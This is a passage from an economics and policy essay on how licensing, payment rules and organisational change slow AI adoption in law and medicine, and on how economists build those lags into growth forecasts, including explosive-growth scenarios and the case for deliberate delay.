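In law, ownership rules keep out the firms most likely to try something new. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by the software company Clio, which found that lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day because they spent so much time finding clients and chasing bills. At the average rate of $260 an hour, that comes to $52 per hour worked, before expenses. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that large businesses with central billing and marketing could sell legal help for $30–50 an hour. Most states prevent this by allowing only lawyers to own law firms.

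Poorer countries with few doctors have not been the first to adopt AI so far, although they might seem to have the most to gain from doing so. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### Changing the law

A reader in the same Effective Altruism Forum discussion argued that excessive regulation is a problem for growth when the economy grows by 2 or 3% a year, but probably wouldn't matter much if it grew by 20 or 30%. This is somewhat circular, because the economy may not grow that fast until the rules change. The growth could still come from making computers, as suggested in a LessWrong discussion of Dourado's essay, even if the sectors on his list stagnate. The AI Futures Project similarly expects AI companies to transform their own research first, since few rules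 apply to them, and then to use what they build to help cut red tape.

Legislators have sometimes moved quickly. Texas legalised will-writing software within months of a court ruling against it, and Parliament amended the Electric Lighting Act after six years. But video consultations had been workable for about two decades before Medicare widely covered them.

In Texas, customers already owned the software and could see what they were about to lose. Few patients had tried a video visit at home before 2020, but once millions had, Congress kept renewing the payment rules. The size of a technology's advantage may matter less than how many voters have already experienced it. If so, consumers who ask chatbots for medical advice today are making chatbots harder to ban later.

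### Delay as a policy choice

Some economists and lawyers think governments can largely choose how long the lag lasts. Jason Furman writes in *Regulating AI* that AI's effect on productivity is likely to depend partly on policymakers. Curl and colleagues argue that nothing intrinsic to legal services makes them expensive, and recommend reforms such as regulatory sandboxes and more arbitration. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prescription as well as a prediction.

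The best evidence for this view is that HITECH sped up hospitals' adoption of electronic records, and that emergency rules helped spread telemedicine within weeks. But HITECH cost billions of dollars and had little clear effect on doctors' offices. The emergency also changed patients' behaviour as well as the rules, so a government that copied only the rules should expect a smaller effect.

Even if a delay is a choice, governments may not choose to shorten it. Dourado would agree that politicians could remove most of the obstacles on his list, but he doubts that they will. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that decades of accumulating veto points have left the American government bad at ordinary policymaking. They have also pointed to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite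 the obvious drawbacks. Governments can also choose to lengthen a lag, as Illinois did for AI therapy.

### Payment and reorganisation

Another view is that licensing is blamed too much for slow adoption. Electric motors took decades to spread without licensing rules to slow them, and the 2025 lapse in Medicare payments reduced telemedicine use, probably far more than expiring licence waivers did. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard. Look at India* (2025) adds that AI projects remain pilots when organisations leave individual users to judge the output and take the blame for errors. Hospitals could change how they assign that responsibility without a new law.

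This explains assistive AI well. For autonomous AI, whether legal permission or profitable payment matters more depends on which is rarer. The table shows the share of patients a service would reach if clinics offered it only when the law permitted it and they would profit, assuming the two conditions are unrelated.

| Hypothetical service | Now | If every state permitted it | If every clinic profited |
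|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted for 10% of patients, profitable for 20% of clinics | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Permitted for 80% of patients, profitable for 5% of clinics | 4% | 5% | 80% |

Autonomous prescribing is closer to the first row, because very few places allow it. The automated eye examination is closer to the second, because few clinics found it worth the trouble even though it was legal and Medicare paid for it. Licensing matters more in general than the eye examination alone would suggest, but less than prescribing alone would.

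### What they predicted and what happened

Few of these forecasts are precise enough to be proved wrong. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* predicted rapid change in particular sectors and much slower change overall, which is roughly what happened. In September 2025, he and Narayanan said the world of 2027 would look pretty much like that of 2025. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that its figures for AI use by doctors, lawyers and government staff were the lowest they would ever be. Doctors' use, at least, has kept rising. Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, would exist by 2027, and that date has not yet passed.

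The most useful test is the set of predictions that the two camps made together in November 2025, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI could not make scientific discoveries on its own.

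AI models improved quickly in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions that year. But AI has spread gradually, as both camps expected. About a quarter of American firms use it, and as late as July 2026 a doctor was still reviewing every prescription that Utah's best-known AI renewed. This is decent evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim that better models don't automatically spread faster, although a year is a very short test.

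Much of the remaining dispute is about what to count. The AI Futures Project's 76% figure is for doctors who used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a 2024 American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, while the American Bar Association's surveys show 30% in 2024. If we count only decisions that AI makes without professional review, the figure in both professions is close to zero. Professionals can therefore be taking up AI faster than any earlier technology while giving it hardly any authority to decide on its own.

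Long-range surveys don't settle whether AI will repeat the old lags. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The paper explains that the later milestone also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence of how wording affects people's answers than of how long AI will take to spread.

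### Observations that would separate the views

Utah could soon provide a direct test of whether licensing slows adoption. If doctors stop approving each of Doctronic's renewals, fast growth in renewals and similar moves by other states would mean the doctor's signature was probably the main obstacle, while little growth would mean it was not.

To test the payment view, researchers could compare clinics in the same state that use the same autonomous product but are paid differently. If the payment view is right, adoption should be much faster where a clinic receives a fixed sum per patient than where it earns a fee for each reading. If Dourado's argument is right, adoption should differ little, since both clinics face the same rules.

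Illinois's ban on AI therapy tests whether AI can bypass the usual adoption lags. If people there use general chatbots for emotional support as often as people in neighbouring states without a ban, the law governs little beyond therapists. A court ruling that ChatGPT had practised law illegally would be a more severe test, because it could force OpenAI to change the product itself.

It would also help to know how long professionals spend on each review and how often they overrule the AI. If the average review of a renewal fell from three minutes to ten seconds, official figures would still record each one as a doctor's decision, but AI would in effect be deciding. The case that AI is repeating the old lags would then be much weaker than it looked.

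Finally, AI may come to do most AI research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should revise their assumptions if more than half of that research becomes substantially automated. The AI Futures Project points out that AI companies already use their own latest models in their work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. But if AI companies automate their research and patients still need a doctor's signature for blood-pressure pills, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the limits on AI outside the laboratory.

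## What the lags mean for economic forecasts

To forecast how much AI will raise output, economists have to assume how widely people will use it. Most of their methods boil down to a short formula:

gain = share of spending affected × cost saving × adoption

The gain here is the fall in the cost of producing the economy's current output. For small changes, this roughly equals the percentage rise in output.

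Suppose AI cuts costs by 20% wherever firms use it, and regulated sectors make up 25% of spending. If adoption reaches 60% in every sector by year 10, total costs fall by 0.20 × 0.60, or 12%. If adoption reaches only 15% in regulated sectors and 60% elsewhere, total costs fall by 9.75%. Regulated sectors contribute 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.15, or 0.75%, of that reduction, and the rest of the economy contributes 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.60, or 9%.

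By year 10, the lag in regulated sectors has lowered output by 2.25%, or about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. Under this formula, the loss could never be much larger, because the gain would still be 9% if regulated sectors didn't use AI at all.

A lag can also lower the cost saving without lowering adoption. Suppose regulated sectors reach 60% adoption like other sectors, but AI saves them only 5% because a professional has to check everything it produces. They then contribute 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.60, which is 0.75% again, and the total is still 9.75%. This case is probably closer to what has happened so far. American health care businesses are about as likely as other firms to use AI, but nearly all clinical use is assistive. A forecaster who looked only at adoption surveys would conclude there was no lag.

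### When one sector holds back the others

The formula gives regulated sectors a fixed weight of 25%, which is reasonable only if AI's effects are small. Suppose instead that the economy needs regulated and other services in fixed proportions, so that more software can't make up for a shortage of nurses. At the start, 25 of every 100 workers are in regulated sectors.

If productivity doubles in the other sectors, the original output takes 37.5 workers there and still takes 25 in regulated sectors, or 62.5 in total, so all 100 workers can produce 1.6 times as much as before. However productive the other sectors become, the original output still takes 25 workers in regulated sectors, so total output can't exceed four times its starting level.

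| Productivity in the other 75% | Rise in output if regulated sectors improve equally | Rise if they stand still | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as high | 25% | 18% | 29% |
| 2 times | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 times | 900% | 208% | 77% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 300% | Nearly all |

When the improvement is modest, the share of the gain that is lost is close to the regulated sectors' 25% share of the economy, and the simple formula is fairly accurate. With a tenfold improvement, three-quarters of the gain is lost. Forecasters can therefore nearly ignore the regulated sectors if they expect little from AI, but not if they expect it to transform the economy.

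In the doubling example, regulated sectors end up with 40% of all workers. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease. A sector where productivity barely grows still has to pay wages that compete with those elsewhere, so its prices rise and it takes up a growing share of people's spending. In slides on AI and growth, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) describes growth as constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

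The example also assumes that workers can move into regulated sectors, but licensing makes that difficult. An office worker who loses her job to AI can't start work as a nurse the next month. If nobody could move, there would be no more nursing than before, so under fixed proportions output would not rise at all. Licensing can therefore slow growth by limiting who may enter a profession, as well as by limiting what AI may do in it.

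But the assumption of fixed proportions is too strict. People can replace some doctor visits with a chatbot, and avoid some treatment by exercising more or driving more safely.

### Weak links

Jones calls the essential tasks that limit everything else "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), repeats his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Building the rest of the shuttle far better would not have saved it. Jones's essay also points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. People are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

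Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. Suppose machines become unlimitedly productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while everything else stays the same. Then:

output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

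| Tasks with unlimited productivity | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all paid labour, a third of GDP | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Everything outside regulated sectors, 75% of GDP | 81% | 300% | 6,300% |

The last row applies the formula to the hypothetical economy above, which has unlimited productivity in three-quarters of its activity. Its output would less than double at a σ of 0.3, but would be 64 times as large at 0.75. Estimates of how much regulated sectors will hold back a very capable AI therefore depend mostly on a guess about σ.

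Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had never automated any task that people still did in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their total factor productivity growth between then and 2023. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have held output back. If this is right, a rule that reserves a task for people may do little harm at first but a great deal over several decades.

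The evidence for the 87% is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks people had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". When they assumed that automation had been only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between productivity growth in machines and in workers fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which would remove most of the case for automation as the main source of growth.

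Their examples of weak links are practical, such as looking after a patient with dementia through the night. A law requiring a doctor's signature would have the same effect on output as a task no machine could do, but a legislature could remove that weak link by repealing the law.

### Ten-year forecasts

The three-part formula is a shortened version of one in Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared in 2024. It has a fourth term because AI saves labour costs and not the cost of buildings or machines. With his numbers, it comes to:

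0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

About 20% of GDP comes from tasks exposed to AI. Firms find AI worth using for 23% of those tasks, where it cuts labour costs by 27%, and labour makes up 57% of the tasks' total cost. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.7% rise in total factor productivity over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's adoption term, the 23%, comes from a study of computer vision, not from the history of any technology. The study estimated how many tasks would be worth automating at the prices of the time, so the figure leaves out both falling prices and the delays that occur even when a technology is worth buying.

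Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with different numbers:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8%

This estimate is 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's. The largest part of the difference comes from exposure to AI, which is three times as high as in his estimate. Adoption is roughly twice as high, because computing costs are assumed to fall by 22% a year, making more tasks worth automating.

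They also use history to forecast the gains from AI, which they expect to add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year to productivity growth. The lower figure is the rise during America's computer boom from 1996 to 2007, and the higher is the rise during Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s. They reason that electricity took about thirty years to affect productivity and that machine learning, the kind of AI that learns from data, took off in the 1990s, so the gains should come in the 2020s.

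That argument depends mostly on the choice of starting date, and a thirty-year lag means little until we know what it measures. If we count from the launch of ChatGPT instead, the gains arrive in about 2052.

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth*, quotes Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate that generative AI could raise American productivity growth by almost 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years "following widespread business adoption". Goldman Sachs did not give a date for that adoption, so its forecast leaves out the lag altogether. People often omit the condition when they quote the figure.

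OECD economists treat adoption more carefully. Their 2024 study, *Miracle or Myth*, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, published in 2025 by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, uses three possible adoption curves: a slow one based on electricity, a medium one based on computers and the internet, and a fast one based on mobile phones. They count only firms that use AI regularly in core parts of the business, and expect between 30% and about 60% of American firms to do so by 2034. In the countries with most to gain, such as the United States and Britain, this would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

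*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to all OECD and G20 countries and includes the effects of trade. On the medium curve, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person, depending on the country. On average, the gains are about 50% larger if AI spreads like mobile phones and 40% smaller if it spreads like electricity, so the choice of curve alone can change the forecast by a factor of 2.5.

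The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university group that estimates how policies affect the American federal budget, also forecasts with an explicit adoption curve. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) multiplies a version of Acemoglu's formula by the share of worthwhile uses that firms have adopted. He bases the curve on computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each of which 40 to 50% of workers were using about ten years after launch. In the forecast, AI's contribution to annual productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then fades as firms run out of new uses. Output is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would be without AI. In a very preliminary calculation, the group found that this could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035.

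Arnon's adoption rate is the share of profitable tasks that AI has taken on. Workers have taken up AI much faster than his curve rises, but that doesn't necessarily mean the curve is too slow, because a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week has given it very few of those tasks.

| Forecast | Adoption assumption | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 23% of exposed tasks | 0.07 points of total factor productivity |
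| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 50% of exposed tasks | 0.68 points of total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | Gains like those from electricity or computers, starting in 2024 | 0.8–1.3 points of productivity |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 forecast | 30–60% of American firms by 2034 | 0.4–1.3 points of labour productivity in the leading countries |
| Filippucci and colleagues, trade forecast | Medium curve, like computers and the internet | 0.1–0.95 points of income per person |
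| Arnon | One curve, like earlier digital technologies | 0.2 points of total factor productivity at the peak |

None of these forecasts includes a separate lag for regulated sectors. In the OECD's 2026 formula, exposure to AI differs between sectors, but the adoption rate differs only between countries, so an American hospital and an American advertising agency are assumed to adopt AI at the same speed. Aghion and Bunel warn that a lack of competition among AI companies could reduce the gains, but they don't adjust their forecast for this or for licensing.

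Adding such a lag would probably not change these forecasts much. In the worked example, the lag reduced the gain from 12% to 9.75%, or by about a fifth. The same reduction would lower the OECD's highest figure for 2026 from 0.95 points a year to about 0.77. This drop of about 0.18 points is much smaller than the difference between the OECD's slow and fast curves.

Even a fifth may be too much, because the forecasts already include only small gains from some regulated work. Arnon counts only 23% of the tasks of doctors, nurses and other health practitioners as exposed to AI, compared with 68% in business and financial occupations. Delays in using AI for tasks it can hardly do have little effect on the gains. Finance is also heavily regulated but has adopted AI quickly, so a forecaster would be wrong to give every regulated sector the same lag. However, the exposure figures are based on what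 language models could do in 2023. As AI becomes capable of more of a doctor's work, regulation will delay larger gains.

### Explosive growth

Some economists think AI could make the economy grow by 30% a year or more. Their argument starts from the fact that people are hard to multiply and machines are not. If machines could do every task, a country could build more of them, use the extra output to build still more, and never run short of workers. The stock of machines would then grow each year by:

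growth of machines = share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − depreciation

With the values that Jones and Tonetti use (20% of output invested, 5% annual depreciation and 40 cents of output per dollar of capital), the capital stock grows by 3% a year. If better AI raised output to $1.60 per dollar of capital, the stock would grow by 27% a year, and output would grow even faster if the machines kept improving.

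The argument depends on machines doing every task. If one essential task still needed a person, it would eventually limit output, as in the example with regulated sectors. A licensing law that requires a person to do the task could be enough to create that limit.

In a 2023 review of the case for explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They left open several questions, including how strictly governments would regulate AI.

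*GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, lets people simulate such scenarios. It includes some bottlenecks, since machines can't perfectly replace the tasks people still do. But it has no rules against automating particular occupations, such as lawyers and judges, though the paper mentions such rules as a possible addition. The omission matters far more here than in Acemoglu's forecast, where the effect is only 0.07 points a year and a licensing law could delay very little.

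Jones and Tonetti simulated two possible futures, neither of which includes a separate lag for regulated sectors. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, which is impossible, so the model no longer describes a real economy by then.

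They also tried leaving 3% of tasks permanently to people. In the slower future, this made no visible difference for 75 years, because plenty of other tasks remained to automate. But eventually growth fell toward 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Permanent licensing rules might similarly seem harmless for a long time.

Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, reports in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that Jones's fastest scenario is 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to economists taking weak links far more seriously than AI researchers do.

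The history of regulated sectors supports the economists' view that weak links can survive long after a technology is good enough to remove them, as they did for two decades with video consultations. But it also shows that governments can remove a legal weak link within weeks when they have a strong enough reason.

### How well have people forecast AI?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year, and it reached 94% by September.

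This is good evidence that people underestimate how fast AI improves and how much customers will pay for it, but it is much weaker evidence about adoption in regulated work. AI companies can earn a great deal from programmers who use AI all day while doctors still review every prescription. And $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP, so spending on AI could grow enormously without much of it coming from hospitals or courts.

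In a survey published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. If Todd is right about the usual direction of error, it may well happen earlier. But these forecasts are about AI's ability and don't cover whether it would be allowed to do the work, so they give no date for adoption.

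Forecasts of when all work will be automated are even less stable. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys a year apart, which makes the estimate of little use to anyone planning a budget.

Productivity statistics won't soon show which economic forecasts are right. Firms are still reorganising around AI, and the productivity J-curve suggests that official figures understate growth during that period.

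### Is delay a loss?

In all these forecasts, slower adoption counts as lost output. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show that delaying adoption can be worthwhile if a technology might turn out to be dangerous.

In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, by which they mean that it proves to have seriously harmful uses. They have in mind harms such as disinformation and cyberattacks as well as threats to human survival. Some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to go back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If μ₀ is the initial probability that there will be a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the probability after t quiet years is:

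μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

In their example, μ₀ is 20% and λ is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the probability has fallen to about 8%. A sector should switch when the extra output from doing so is worth more than the harm it risks. Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Putting their numbers into their formula gives the best share of sectors to have switched at each date:

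| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is still coming | Best adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | Best adoption if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The best adoption path resembles the first half of an ordinary diffusion curve, slow for decades and then rapid. Adoption should mostly be slower when the technology improves faster, because a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that waiting a few decades hardly matters by comparison.

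These results depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. At 2.6% a year, it is only 13% better after 20 years, so the loss from waiting is very small. If it began 25% better, the best adoption rate after 20 years under the same formula would be 36% instead of 3%, and every sector should have switched after about 34 years instead of 43. The damage estimates are also guesses, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain all the numbers are.

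The model gives only limited support to the existing rules that delay AI. It implies that adoption should be slowed in the sectors where AI could do the most harm, but licensing laws are not designed to target those sectors. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. Licensing laws don't keep AI off social media, though they usually require a doctor to renew a blood-pressure prescription.

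They do propose a "regulatory sandbox", but it works differently from Utah's. Sectors with little potential for harm could use AI freely, and the government would bar the others from using it until a fixed date. In their model, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation, because companies don't bear all the damage they cause and so adopt AI too early.

The case against delay is that people are harmed while they wait. Waymo's driverless cars seem to be in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that held for other driverless cars, each year of delay in replacing human drivers would lead to injuries that the technology could have prevented. Similarly, a rule that protects patients from an AI's mistakes doesn't help a patient who can't get an appointment. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delay only postpones output, and later wealth can make up for that, but it can't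 compensate people who die in the meantime.

How much harm a delay does depends on whether the technology works. Computer-aided detection in mammography turned out not to improve diagnosis, so waiting for the large studies before paying for it would have done patients little harm and saved a lot of money. The same wait would be much harder to defend for a treatment or a car that is clearly safer than the alternative.

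Slowing AI in clinics and law firms may also do little about the worst risks. Jones argues in his 2026 essay that weak links delay AI's benefits but may hasten its dangers, because a criminal has to break only one link to cause great damage. A criminal using AI to attack a bank or a virology laboratory would not need a licence. If the main risks come from such people, a hospital that waits ten years to adopt AI gives up the benefits without becoming much safer.

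Finally, Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns about a technology's dangers at the same speed however few people use it, though they acknowledge that early use may help people learn. The assumption is probably wrong in medicine, because regulators can't find out how often an AI misses a dangerous drug interaction until it has handled many real patients. Utah's trial, in which doctors check each renewal, produces such evidence during the delay. A complete ban produces almost none, so after ten years regulators might know little more about whether to lift it.
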